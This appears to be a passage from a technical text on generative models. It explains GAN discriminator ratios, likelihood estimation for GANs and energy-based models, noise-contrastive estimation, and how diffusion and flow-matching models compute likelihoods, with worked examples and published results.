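Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced GANs as a pair of networks. The generator G turns a vector of random noise z into an item G(z). The discriminator D takes an item and returns a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the item came from the training data rather than from the generator. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase, and the generator to decrease, the value

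V = average of log D(x) over real items x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over noise z.

A discriminator that outputs 0.5 for every item gives V = 2 log 0.5, or about −1.39. If it instead outputs 0.9 for every real item and 0.1 for every generated item, V rises to 2 log 0.9, or about −0.21.

Each round of training has two steps, neither of which uses the probability density of an image. The program first draws a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise V. It then draws new noise and adjusts the generator. Because the discriminator is differentiable, its gradient shows how to change each pixel of a generated image to make it look more real, and backpropagation turns this into changes to the generator's weights.

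Early in training, the discriminator easily recognizes generated items, and D(G(z)) might be 0.001. The term log(1 − D) is then almost flat, so the generator hardly learns. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended training the generator to increase log D(G(z)) instead. At D = 0.001 this makes the gradient about a thousand times stronger, and the ideal solution stays the same. They also warned against training the generator for too long without updating the discriminator, because the generator can then map many noise vectors to the same output, a failure now called mode collapse.

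### What the discriminator estimates

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / [p_data(x) + p_gen(x)],

where p_data and p_gen are the densities of the real and generated items. Rearranging gives D*/(1 − D*) = p_data/p_gen. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan derive the same ratio from Bayes' rule and point out that a classifier can estimate it from samples alone, even when neither density has a usable formula.

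Suppose the real data come from the earlier coin circuit, and the generator draws two independent bits that are each 1 with probability 3/4.

| Output | Probability in the data | Probability under the generator | Best D | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 5/8 | 9/16 | 0.53 | 10/9 |
| (1,0) or (0,1), each | 1/8 | 3/16 | 0.40 | 2/3 |
| (0,0) | 1/8 | 1/16 | 0.67 | 2 |

For (0,0), the discriminator's value of 0.67 means that this output is twice as common in the data as among the generator's samples. The value would be the same if the two probabilities were two in a billion and one in a billion. Here we know the generator's probability is 1/16, so we can multiply it by 2 to get the data's probability, 1/8. In an ordinary GAN, both probabilities are unknown, and we can't work out either one from their ratio alone.

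The discriminator becomes less informative as the generator improves. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that V, with the best discriminator, reaches its minimum of −log 4 only when the generator's distribution equals the data's. D then equals 1/2 for every item, whether common or rare. Their proof that training reaches this point assumes networks of unlimited capacity and the best discriminator at every step, which real training does not have.

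The ratio is more useful to a copier whose student has an exact density, such as a normalizing flow. The copier can train a classifier to separate the teacher's samples from the student's, then multiply the student's density by the estimated ratio. The product estimates the teacher's density where that density exists, even if the teacher has no formula for it. The estimate is poor when the two sets of samples hardly overlap, because the classifier's output D is then always close to 0 or 1, and small errors in D cause large errors in the ratio.

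*Time-dependent density estimation using binary classifiers* (2025) reduces this problem by comparing distributions that are close together. It defines a gradual path between two distributions and uses classifiers to learn how fast the log-density at a fixed point changes along that path. If the density at the start is known, adding up the changes gives the log-density at the end. The method does not train a generator against the classifier, and its developers did not see the instability common in GAN training. They have not yet compared it rigorously with other density models.

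### Why a generated image has no density

Suppose a generator takes one random number z and returns the two values (z, z²). Every output lies on a parabola, which has zero area. A density over the plane would have to be zero everywhere off the curve, and no finite values on the curve could make the total probability 1. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016) explain in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* that a GAN's density at any particular point can likewise be either infinite or exactly zero.

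The same happens in a typical image generator on a much larger scale. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 3,145,728 values. If the generator computes all of them from 512 noise values, its outputs fill a surface of at most 512 dimensions, which has zero volume in the space of images. A photograph that is off this surface, even by one brightness level in one pixel, has a density of zero.

Real photographs fall outside the set of images a GAN can generate. Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, searched for the noise vector that would best reproduce a given image. The search found almost identical copies of pictures the GAN had generated, but the error was about ten times larger for training photographs. Given a photograph of a bird, the search typically found a realistic picture of a different bird.

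A generator can have a density even if it has no inverse. If z follows a standard normal distribution, z² has a well-defined density for positive values even though z and −z give the same result. *Unifying Generative Models with Path Integrals* (2026) makes this point with a one-dimensional example. It adds that a low-dimensional noise vector does not rule out a density either, because variational autoencoders also start from one but add random noise to the output, which spreads the distribution over the whole space.

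Image files store whole numbers, so each file does have an ordinary probability under the generator, which is the share of noise vectors that produce it after rounding. This probability is zero for nearly all files, because a deterministic generator with 512 noise values of 32 bits each can produce at most 2^16,384 different images, out of about 2^25,000,000 possible files of the same size. For the images it can produce, finding the probability is a counting problem like the one for the OR circuits.

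### Estimating a GAN's likelihood

Wu and colleagues made the density well defined by adding normally distributed noise to each output. The density of an image x is then the average, over all noise vectors z, of a bell curve centred on G(z). Estimating this average from randomly drawn vectors fails in practice because hardly any of them produce an image close to x. The kernel density estimate, a common estimator, has this weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues used it in 2014 for lack of anything better, but warned that it works poorly in high dimensions.

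Annealed importance sampling approaches the right noise vectors gradually. It uses a series of intermediate distributions with weights

f_t(z) = p(z) · p(x | z)^β_t,

where p(z) is the density of the noise vectors, p(x | z) is the height of the bell curve at x, and β_t rises in small steps from 0 to 1. A run starts with a random z and a weight of 1. At each stage, the program multiplies the weight by f_t(z)/f_{t−1}(z) and then moves z a little, using a random procedure that preserves the new distribution. The final weight, averaged over many runs, is an unbiased estimate of the density of x. Its logarithm tends to be too low, but the error shrinks with more stages.

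Wu and colleagues used 16 runs per image, with 10,000 distributions and ten gradient steps at each stage, or about 1.6 million gradient computations for one 28-by-28-pixel image. To check the accuracy, they also ran the procedure backwards on generated images, for which they knew the noise vector, to get an upper estimate. The forward and backward estimates differed by less than 1 nat for five of the six networks and by about 10 nats for the larger GAN. A nat is the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits.

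The table gives average log-likelihoods for unseen images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Higher is better, and the values can be positive because densities can exceed 1.

| Model | Noise values | Annealed importance sampling (nats) | Kernel density estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 50 | 991 | 351 |
| GAN | 50 | 627 | 300 |
| Variational autoencoder | 10 | 705 | 409 |
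| GAN | 10 | 329 | 260 |

The older estimator was off by hundreds of nats and ranked the smaller autoencoder above the larger one. Wu and colleagues also could not see a difference in quality between the two GANs' pictures, although the models' likelihoods differed by almost 300 nats, or a factor of about 10^130 in density.

The larger GAN had nearly the same log-likelihood on its training images, 648 nats, as on unseen ones, so it had not just memorized them. It did produce some digits too rarely. Out of 100 samples, 37 were ones and only one was a two. But producing a digit ten times too rarely lowers the log-likelihood of images of that digit by at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, which explains very little of the 364-nat gap between the GAN and the autoencoder. The GANs also failed to reproduce some individual digits from any noise vector, which suggests that they were missing particular ways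 of writing a digit.

These likelihoods are for the GAN plus the added noise. A better-fitting noise model raised the larger GAN's result on held-out images by about 79 nats, far too little to close the gap.

Friedman and Weiss repeated the exercise with much stronger GANs, using 500 stages and four runs. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL had an FID of 1.88, better than a diffusion model's 2.92, but its likelihood was much worse, at 7.27 bits per dimension against 2.99. A StyleGAN-XL trained only on photographs of herons assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to unseen photographs of herons. The estimated likelihoods were higher for images with large flat areas. Other researchers had found similar behaviour in models with exact densities, so it is not unique to GANs.

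### Adversarial training with a known density

The estimates do not show whether GANs have poor likelihoods because of the generator's design or the training method. Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017), in *Flow-GAN*, separated the two by using a normalizing flow as the generator, which let them compute its density exactly without adding output noise. They trained the same flow design on CIFAR-10 in three ways: by maximizing likelihood, against a discriminator, and with a weighted sum of both objectives.

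| Training | Exact bits per dimension | Kernel density estimate | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3.54 | 7.82 | 2.92 |
| Adversarial | 8.53 | 8.28 | 5.76 |
| Both | 4.21 | 7.79 | 3.90 |

The Inception Score is higher when an image classifier labels each picture confidently and the pictures cover many categories. Adversarial training produced the best pictures by this measure, but its likelihood was worse than that of a model that treats all pixel values as equally probable, which scores 8 bits. The likelihood got worse during training while the pictures improved. Since all three versions used the same kind of flow, the training objective must be responsible. A student with an exact density formula can therefore still estimate probabilities poorly if its training only rewarded realistic samples.

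High likelihood and good sample quality do not always conflict. On MNIST, the combined objective reached 3,343 nats, compared with 3,335 for maximum likelihood alone and 1,604 for adversarial training, and it had the best sample quality of the three. But a simple model that placed an identical bell curve around each training image sometimes did better than the adversarially trained flow on both measures, even though it could only generate noisy copies of those images. Good values on both measures are therefore weak evidence that a model can produce anything new.

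Recent few-step generators suggest that fast sampling may not require giving up the density. *Few-Step Boltzmann Generators via Scalable Likelihood Flow Maps* (2026) presents SCALLOP, which computes likelihoods with a forward pass of the network and needs no Jacobian determinant. In a test on a small molecule with 66 coordinates, it used four network evaluations and reached an effective sample size of 8.8%, so 1,000 proposals, weighted to correct for the model's errors, were worth about 88 perfect samples. Three competing few-step methods reached between 6.6% and 9.7%. A large image has tens of thousands of times as many dimensions as this molecule, so the result does not yet show that the same is possible for images.

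### Energies and the normalizing constant

An energy-based model assigns each item x a number E(x), its energy, and defines the probability as

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−E(x′)).

The sum runs over all possible items x′, and for continuous data it becomes an integral. Low energy means high probability. Almost any network that returns a single number can serve as E, provided Z is finite, so the designer need not choose an order for the elements or make the network invertible.

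For three possible items with energies 0, 1 and 2, the weights are 1, 0.368 and 0.135. Dividing each weight by their sum, Z = 1.503, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For a picture of 100 black-or-white pixels, the sum has 2^100 terms, about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that evaluated a billion energies per second would need around 40 trillion years to calculate it.

As with any unnormalized weights, Z cancels in the ratio of two probabilities:

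p(x)/p(y) = exp(E(y) − E(x)).

In an energy-based model, an item with energy 0 is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as one with energy 2, whatever other items exist. Computing this ratio exactly takes two network evaluations. A single energy doesn't determine an item's probability, because adding 5 to every energy would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

The same energy function can often be used for several tasks. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) explains that fixing the visible pixels of a damaged picture turns the energy function into a model of the missing ones, with a different Z that the user still doesn't have to compute. Adding the energies of two models multiplies their unnormalized densities, which favours items that are likely under both. However, mixing the two models in fixed proportions requires the ratio of their normalizing constants.

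A teacher and a student assign the same probabilities if their energies differ by the same amount for every item. If the student's energy is 3 higher than the teacher's for one image and 7 higher for another, the two models disagree by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, on the relative probability of the images. Someone copying the teacher can calculate this factor from the energies without knowing either model's normalizing constant.

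There are ways to estimate Z, including annealed importance sampling. Another uses any distribution q that can be sampled and whose entropy can be computed:

log Z ≥ average of −E(x) over samples from q + entropy of q.

In the three-item example, a uniform q gives an estimate of −1 + log 3, or 0.10, while the true log Z is 0.41. The estimate equals log Z only if q matches the model. Since p(x) is exp(−E(x)) divided by Z, underestimating Z makes every probability too high. With the uniform q, the most probable item appears to have probability 0.91 instead of 0.67. Underestimating Z therefore makes an energy-based model look better than it is, whereas the lower bounds used for variational autoencoders make them look worse than they are.

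### Sampling from an energy function

Energy-based models and GANs both lack an exact, usable likelihood, but only GANs offer good sampling in exchange. An energy-based model has no built-in procedure for turning noise into an item, so people usually sample from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from some item and repeatedly changes it at random, following rules that make its distribution approach the desired one.

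In a simple version, the program proposes a small random change from x to x′ and accepts it with probability min(1, exp(E(x) − E(x′))). It always accepts a change that lowers the energy, and it accepts one that raises the energy by 2 14% of the time. The rule uses only a ratio of probabilities, so it works without Z.

For images and other continuous data, Langevin dynamics uses the gradient of the energy to choose better steps:

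new x = x − η∇E(x) + √(2η) · ξ,

where η is the step size and ξ is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution. The vector −∇E(x) is the score function, since Z does not depend on x and disappears from the gradient of the log-density. For the one-dimensional energy x²/2, whose distribution is the standard normal, a step of size 0.1 from x = 3 leads to 2.7 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.45.

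A fixed step size introduces a small error. In this example, the samples settle at a variance of 1.05 instead of 1. An additional accept-or-reject test removes the error, but many training methods skip it and run a fixed number of steps.

Moving from one cluster of likely items to another is a more serious problem. If all paths between two clusters cross a region where the energy is 20 higher, the density there is about 500 million times lower. A chain that starts in one cluster may almost never reach the other, and its samples will then contain the clusters in the wrong proportions. Successive samples from one chain also resemble each other, so getting a new independent sample takes many more steps.

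An early energy-based model scored worse than a GAN at generating images. *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model* (Che, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) lists an FID, where lower is better, of 40.58 on CIFAR-10 for an energy-based model from 2019, compared with 21.7 for the GAN used as the paper's starting point.

The owner of an energy-based model can avoid the repeated computation by training a separate generator to imitate it. Dai and Du describe the standard method, which minimizes the reverse KL divergence between the generator (the student) and the energy-based model (the teacher). This divergence equals the average energy the teacher assigns to the student's samples, minus the student's entropy, plus log Z. Training can ignore log Z because it does not depend on the student. The trained student produces each sample in one pass, but it tends to miss some of the teacher's clusters, as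 is usual with reverse KL.

### Learning by telling data from noise

Training an energy-based model by maximum likelihood is difficult because it requires sampling from the model throughout training, which is difficult. Each update lowers the energy of the training examples and raises the energy of newly drawn samples.

Noise-contrastive estimation replaces those samples with noise from a fixed distribution whose density is known. A classifier learns to distinguish data from noise, as in a GAN, but the energy-based model itself supplies the classifier's answer. With equal numbers of real and noise items, the answer for an item x is

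D(x) = m(x) / [m(x) + n(x)], with m(x) = exp(−E(x) − c),

where n(x) is the noise density and c is an extra number that training adjusts along with the network. The best classifier needs the correct ratio of data density to noise density. Since n(x) is known, this forces m(x) to match the data density itself, including its overall scale, and c becomes an estimate of log Z.

Suppose the data follow the three-item distribution above and the noise is uniform. The best answer for the first item is 0.67/(0.67 + 0.33), or about 0.67, which corresponds to a ratio of 2. Multiplying that ratio by the noise probability of 1/3 gives the item's probability, also about 0.67. If the item's energy is 0, c must be about 0.41, which matches the logarithm of 1.503.

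The method gives the model's absolute probabilities as well as their ratios, but only as accurately as the classifier has learned. Because the noise is fixed, it becomes easy to tell apart from the data once the model has roughly learned the distribution of even a few of the variables, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that learning then slows dramatically. A GAN avoids this because its generator produces increasingly difficult examples, but their density is unknown.

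### A GAN with its discriminator

Che and colleagues combined a trained GAN's two networks into an energy-based model. If d(x) is the logit of the discriminator, log[D/(1 − D)], then a perfect discriminator satisfies

p_data(x) = p_gen(x) · exp(d(x)).

With an imperfect discriminator, the right-hand side may not add up to 1, so it needs a normalizing constant. It also contains p_gen, which nobody can compute. Che and colleagues avoided p_gen by moving the problem to the noise vectors, where the corresponding energy is

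E(z) = −log p(z) − d(G(z)).

Both terms are easy to calculate. Running Langevin dynamics on z makes noise vectors more common if the discriminator scores their images as realistic. The generator then turns the resulting z into an image.

On CIFAR-10, the method lowered the GAN's FID from 21.7 to 15.42 and raised its Inception Score from 8.22 to 9.09 without changing the generator's weights. In a test with 25 clusters of points in a plane, the share of samples close to a cluster centre rose from 70% to 98%. Each image requires a series of Langevin steps instead of one network evaluation. The method can't recover kinds of images that the generator never produces, because it only changes how often each noise vector comes up.

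Despite the paper's title, the construction does not give the relative probability of two given images. The energy function over images still contains log p_gen, so only the energy function over noise vectors can be computed. The construction also requires both networks, so someone who only receives pictures from a service can't apply it to the original model.

### Energy-based and autoregressive language models

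Dai and Du use the term "energy-based" broadly enough to cover autoregressive models, with the negative log-probability of the whole text as the energy. The normalizing constant is then 1, which avoids the usual difficulty of computing it.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) proved in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that the connection works in both directions. Every energy function over texts of limited length corresponds to exactly one set of next-token probabilities, given a fixed way of dividing the energy among the tokens. In the coin example, an energy-based model might give the output (1,1) a weight of 5 and the other three outputs a weight of 1 each. The outputs starting with 1 then have a total weight of 6, and those starting with 0 have a total weight of 2. So the first bit is 1 with probability 6/8, or 3/4, as in the chain-rule calculation.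 To choose the first bit with the right probability, the autoregressive model needs the total weight of everything that could follow.

Converting next-token probabilities into an energy takes computation proportional to the vocabulary size times the length of the text. Converting an energy into next-token probabilities takes far more, because it requires sums over all continuations. For 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470 possible texts.

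In practice, developers approximate the expensive conversion by training. When they fine-tune a language model to earn a high reward R without moving too far from a reference model, the ideal result is an energy-based model with

p(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)) / Z(x)

for a reply y to a prompt x, in the standard setting with equal weight on the two goals. If the reference model gives two replies a probability of 0.5 each and their rewards are 0 and 1, their new probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73. With only two replies Z is easy to compute, but for all possible replies it isn't. Reinforcement learning therefore trains an autoregressive student to approximate this distribution, and the student can sample quickly and compute the exact probability of each token sequence.

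Blondel and colleagues also bounded the error of such a student. If each of its next-token values, before normalization, is within ε of the ideal value, the KL divergence in either direction is at most 2Tε nats for texts of up to T tokens. For example, if ε is 0.001 and texts have up to 1,000 tokens, the divergence is at most 2 nats. In experiments with tiny language models, for which they could compute Z exactly, both kinds of model reached the same minimum loss when trained on the same data.

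The proof of equivalence treats both models as unlimited tables with an entry for every possible text. A real autoregressive network has to use the tokens so far to estimate the total weight of all possible continuations. Under standard assumptions, this is infeasible for the formula-and-solution strings of Lin and colleagues.

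## Diffusion and flow-matching models: probabilities at a high cost

Many leading image and video generators are diffusion or flow-matching models. Both turn random noise into data over many small steps, using the same neural network at each step. Anyone who has the weights can also compute a lower bound or a numerical estimate of an image's likelihood, but this usually takes hundreds of network evaluations per image.

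### Adding noise and removing it

To train a diffusion model, a program takes an example from the dataset, picks a noise level s, and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to every value in the example. The network receives the noisy example and s, and predicts the clean example. Training reduces the squared error of this prediction across all noise levels, the highest of which hide the data almost completely.

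Many clean items could have led to the same noisy one, so the network can't recover the original with certainty. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of all possible originals, weighted by how probable each one is given the noisy item. This average determines the score function of the noisy data:

score at x = (average clean item − x) / s².

It is the formula used to clean TarFlow's pictures, solved for the gradient. In practice the network often predicts the added noise instead. Chen, Chewi and colleagues explain in *Sampling is as easy as learning the score* (2022) that this also amounts to learning the score function.

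Suppose the data consist of only two values, −1 and 1, each with probability 1/2. At a noise level of 1, a noisy value of 1.5 is about 20 times as likely to have come from 1 as from −1. The average clean value for that noisy value is therefore 0.905, and the score is 0.905 − 1.5, or about −0.6, which is negative because the density rises towards lower values.

Training of this kind needs neither a normalizing constant nor an invertible network, and it never has to draw samples from the model. To generate an item afterwards, the program starts from pure noise and lowers the noise level gradually. If a step reduces the noise variance s² by Δ, the random version of the sampler computes

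new x = x + Δ · score(x) + √Δ · ξ,

where ξ is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution. In the example, reducing the variance from 1 to 0.8 moves x from 1.5 to 1.38 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.45.

The update looks like Langevin dynamics, but the target distribution changes with every step. At high noise levels the clusters in the data merge into one, so a sample does not get trapped in the cluster where it started. A program can also alternate denoising steps with Langevin steps. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), using a fixed amount of computation. The FID was 4.74 with 2,000 denoising steps and 20.43 with 2,000 Langevin steps. Alternating 1,000 of each lowered it to 3.60.

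Flow matching reaches a similar model by a shorter route. The program draws a noise vector x0 and a data item x1, and picks a random point on the straight line between them:

x_t = (1 − t) · x0 + t · x1, with t between 0 and 1.

The network receives x_t and t, and learns to predict the direction of the line, x1 − x0. Many lines pass near any given point, so it learns their average direction, which defines a velocity v(x, t). To generate an item, one starts from noise at t = 0 and follows the velocity to t = 1. With normally distributed noise, the velocity contains the same information as the score function:

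v(x, t) = [x + (1 − t) · score(x)] / t.

The paths tend to be straighter than those of a diffusion model, so sampling can manage with fewer steps.

### The variational lower bound

One way to get a likelihood comes from variational autoencoders, which are easiest to understand as one-step diffusion models. A variational autoencoder draws a hidden vector z from a simple distribution p(z), and a decoder network turns z into a distribution p(x | z) over items. The probability of an item x is the average of p(x | z) over all hidden vectors, weighted by p(z). Estimating this average with random guesses for z is as useless as it was for GANs.

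A second network, the encoder, therefore looks at x and proposes plausible hidden vectors, in the form of a distribution q(z | x). Pauline, Höppe and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces*, derive the resulting bound by rewriting the average with q and applying Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

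log p(x) ≥ average of log p(x | z) over z from q − KL(q(z | x), p(z)).

The first term is high if the decoder can rebuild x from the proposed vectors. The second term penalizes proposing vectors that the model itself would rarely draw. The two sides are equal only if q is the true distribution of z given x.

For example, let z be a fair coin, and let an item have probability 0.8 if z is 1 and 0.2 if z is 0. The item's true probability is 0.5, or a log-likelihood of −1 bit. An encoder that ignores the item and assigns probability 0.5 to each value of z gives a bound of −1.32 bits, or a probability of 0.40. An encoder that assigns the correct probability of 0.8 to z being 1 gives a bound of exactly −1 bit.

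A diffusion model's hidden variables are increasingly noisy versions of the item. Its encoder is the fixed procedure that adds noise, so it does not need to be learned. The bound has one term for each denoising step, which compares the model's step with the ideal step given the clean item. When both steps are normal distributions with the same variance, this comparison reduces to the squared distance between their means. The bound is therefore a weighted sum of denoising errors, and computing the full sum for a model with 1,000 steps takes 1,000 network evaluations.

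The weights in the training loss can greatly affect sample quality. Song and colleagues list two versions of DDPM, an early diffusion model, on CIFAR-10. The version trained on the bound itself had an upper bound of 3.70 bits per dimension and an FID of 13.51. The version trained with a simpler weighting had a similar bound, 3.75 bits, but a much better FID of 3.17.

Song, Murray and colleagues (2021) proved in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* that a particular weighting makes the training loss an upper limit on the forward KL divergence between the data and the random sampler's output. Training with this weighting consistently improved likelihoods, reaching 2.83 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, and made the FID only slightly worse. Training still minimizes only a limit, which Qian, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *Likelihood Matching for Diffusion Models* can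 waste information in the data. They instead approximate the likelihood itself and train a second network to estimate how the score changes from point to point.

### The probability-flow ODE

The other route removes the randomness from sampling. Song and colleagues showed in 2020 that a diffusion sampler can leave out the fresh noise if it also halves the movement along the score:

new x = x + (Δ/2) · score(x).

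With an exact score function and very small steps, the items at each noise level follow the same distribution as before. As the step size approaches zero, the rule becomes an ordinary differential equation (ODE), the probability-flow ODE, which assigns a velocity to every point at every moment. Flow-matching models are defined as ODEs of this kind from the start.

A path without randomness can be followed backwards, from a picture to the noise vector that would produce it. The model is then a normalizing flow with infinitely many thin layers, and the change-of-variables formula turns into a second equation that runs alongside the first:

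dx/dt = v(x, t)
d log p/dt = −div v(x, t).

The divergence, div v, adds up how fast each component of the velocity increases along its own dimension. Where it is positive, neighbouring points move apart and the density falls. Where it is negative, they crowd together and the density rises. To evaluate a picture, one starts at t = 1, follows the velocity back to the noise vector x0 at t = 0, and computes

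log p(x) = log p_noise(x0) − the integral of div v along the path.

A one-dimensional case can be solved by hand. Let the noise be standard normal and the data normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. The flow squeezes the line to half its width, the divergence integrates to −log 2, and the density at zero doubles from 0.40 to 0.80. A computer has to approximate the integral with a finite number of steps. The simplest scheme, Euler's method, applies the divergence at the start of each step to the whole step. Going backwards from the data, one step gives a density at zero of 0.15, two give 0.44, four give 0.61 and eight give 0.70.

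For images, the divergence itself is expensive. It is the sum of the diagonal entries of the Jacobian J, and computing these exactly takes one backward pass through the network per dimension, or 3,072 passes for a small CIFAR-10 picture. Hutchinson's estimator replaces them with a random test. One draws a vector ε of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes ε · Jε, which takes about one backward pass. Take the matrix

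1   2
3   4

with a diagonal sum of 5. If the entries of ε are random signs, the estimate is 10 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ, so the average is 5. The off-diagonal entries cancel out on average but make each single estimate noisy.

Ai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-Based Models*, report that an accurate likelihood usually takes 100 to 1,000 network evaluations. A test set of 10,000 images would therefore take one to ten million. The number of evaluations also matters in scientific work that requires a new density at every step of a Markov chain. Amerio (2026), in *GenSBI*, a software library for such problems, notes that normalizing flows keep an advantage there because they compute each density in a single pass.

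The ODE often gives a better value than the variational bound. For a DDPM on CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues computed 3.28 bits per dimension with the ODE, compared with the bound of 3.75. Part of the difference may arise because they added uniform noise to the pixels for the ODE, while the bound applies to the original integer pixel values. Their best model reached 2.99.

### Likelihoods in a few steps

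Diffusion samplers once needed a thousand steps and now often need fewer than ten. Newer networks take longer steps by predicting the average velocity over a long stretch of the path instead of the velocity at one moment. A shortcut model is trained so that one long step lands where two steps of half the length would. MeanFlow, a related method, learns the average velocity using a formula for how that velocity changes with time.

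Ai and colleagues found that the model can no longer compute valid likelihoods at this speed. Their flow-matching teacher for CIFAR-10 gives 3.12 bits per dimension with 1,024 steps. With one step it gives −111, which is impossible because it would mean an average probability of about 2^340,000 per image. MeanFlow makes excellent pictures in one step, with an FID of 2.80, but its one-step likelihood is −98 bits per dimension.

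The invalid values roughly double whenever the number of steps halves, which suggests that the first backward step causes most of the error. Near the data, the divergence is strongly negative because the flow squeezes noise tightly onto realistic pixel values. A long step applies this divergence to a stretch of the path where the real divergence is much weaker.

Their remedy, F2D2, gives the network a second output, which predicts the average divergence over a jump. For jumps of almost no length, this output is trained on Hutchinson's estimates. For longer jumps, the shortcut version trains it to make one jump agree with two half-jumps, as it does for the velocity. The two outputs share nearly all the network. The additional training took about five hours on eight graphics processors, after roughly a day for the teacher and another for the few-step model.

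The table gives bits per dimension and FID on CIFAR-10 for each number of steps. The best bits-per-dimension value here is the one closest to the teacher's 3.12, not the lowest. "Distilled" means the shortcut model learned its velocities from the teacher.

| Model | Bits, 8 steps | Bits, 4 steps | Bits, 2 steps | Bits, 1 step | FID, 8 steps | FID, 4 steps | FID, 2 steps | FID, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
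| Flow-matching teacher | −9.93 | −24.01 | −52.85 | −111.19 | 20.63 | 64.27 | 146.24 | 313.54 |
| MeanFlow | −9.00 | −21.26 | −46.63 | −97.59 | 4.34 | 5.14 | 2.84 | 2.80 |
| MeanFlow with F2D2 | 2.38 | 1.34 | 1.63 | 3.51 | 3.78 | 4.37 | 2.59 | 3.02 |
| Shortcut with F2D2 | 3.07 | 3.26 | 2.73 | 0.20 | 8.78 | 10.21 | 15.58 | 27.35 |
| Distilled shortcut | −11.42 | −26.82 | −57.72 | −119.42 | 5.01 | 5.41 | 7.13 | 12.75 |
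| Distilled shortcut with F2D2 | 3.12 | 2.87 | 2.38 | 1.62 | 5.68 | 5.96 | 7.35 | 13.76 |

With eight steps, the distilled model matches the teacher's average exactly. Several other values are far off, including 0.20 and 1.62 for the two shortcut models with one step and 1.34 for MeanFlow with four. MeanFlow's error is 1.78 bits per dimension, or about 5,500 bits for a whole image. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, the teacher's value is 3.34, and the distilled model gives 3.51 with eight steps, 3.94 with four, 3.97 with two and only 1.54 with one. The closest agreement was on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where all four values were between 1.64 and 1.75 and the teacher's was 1.75. The CelebA model was also trained on jumps from data to noise. The others were trained only on jumps from noise to data, which they ran in reverse to approximate likelihoods.

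Ai and colleagues stopped training once the likelihood reached the calibrated value, so the matching averages are weaker evidence than they seem. They warn that further training can make the estimates worse. The error for individual images is more informative. With eight steps, the distilled model's error averages 0.41 bits per dimension, compared with 14.47 without F2D2. An error of 0.41 bits per dimension is still about 1,260 bits per image, too much to tell which of two similar images has the higher probability under the teacher.

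Rough likelihoods can still be useful. In one experiment, the program adjusted the starting noise slightly to raise the predicted likelihood before generating the picture. MeanFlow with F2D2 then achieved a better FID in two steps than an ordinary flow-matching model of the same size did in 1,024 steps.

### Where "exact" fails

Researchers often call the ODE's likelihood exact, and it is for items that the ODE itself generates, apart from solver error and the noise in Hutchinson's estimator. Many services run a different sampler, so the likelihood may not be exact for their outputs.

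If the learned score function is imperfect, the random sampler and the ODE produce different distributions. Suppose the data are normal with variance 1, sampling starts at a noise variance of 99, and the network overstates every score by 10%. The ODE then generates items with a variance of 0.63, while the random sampler's items have a variance of 0.83. The ODE gives a density of 0.50 at zero, but the random sampler's density there is 0.44.

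In 2021, Song and colleagues proved that the ODE and the random sampler produce the same distribution if the network's output is the true score function of some diffusion process that ends in the chosen noise distribution. Otherwise, one can compute the ODE's density but only a lower bound on the random sampler's. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) points out that a low training loss limits the random sampler's KL divergence from the data, but not necessarily the ODE's.

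Guidance separates the two samplers even when every score is exact. A text-to-image model usually computes one score for the request and one without it, and combines them:

guided score = general score + w · (score for the request − general score).

With w = 1, this is the score for the request, and larger values strengthen the guidance. Suppose that the data as a whole follow a normal distribution with variance 4 and that the requested items follow one with variance 1, both centred on zero. For w = 2, the formula applied to clean data describes a normal distribution with variance 0.57. But the sampler applies the formula at every noise level. Starting from very strong noise, the ODE produces samples with variance 0.25, and the random sampler produces samples with variance 0.44. Similarly, applying temperature to each token gives a different distribution from sharpening the distribution over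 whole texts.

The owner can still compute a density for the guided ODE by using the guided velocity and its divergence throughout the calculation. The service's pictures come from the guided distribution, so a student model trained on them copies that distribution, and likelihoods from the unguided model don't describe it.

Many image generators also run diffusion on the compressed output of an autoencoder, which is called latent diffusion. As with STARFlow, the density then applies only to the compressed array. If a deterministic decoder expands this array into many more pixel values, the pictures have no density, for the same reason that a GAN's pictures have none. Even the system's owner, who has all the weights, therefore has no pixel likelihoods to share.

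### The score function as a third kind of access

The 1994 theory distinguished generators from evaluators. A diffusion model's weights provide something else directly: for any noisy item and noise level, one network evaluation returns an estimate of the score. Chen and colleagues proved in their 2022 paper that this is enough for sampling, provided that the estimate is accurate. Their main theorem makes four assumptions:

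- The score function is smooth at every noise level. If two items are a distance r apart, their scores differ by at most L · r.
- The average squared size of a data item is finite.
- The KL divergence between the data and a standard normal distribution is finite.
- The network's squared error, averaged over real items with noise added, is at most ε² at every noise level the sampler uses.

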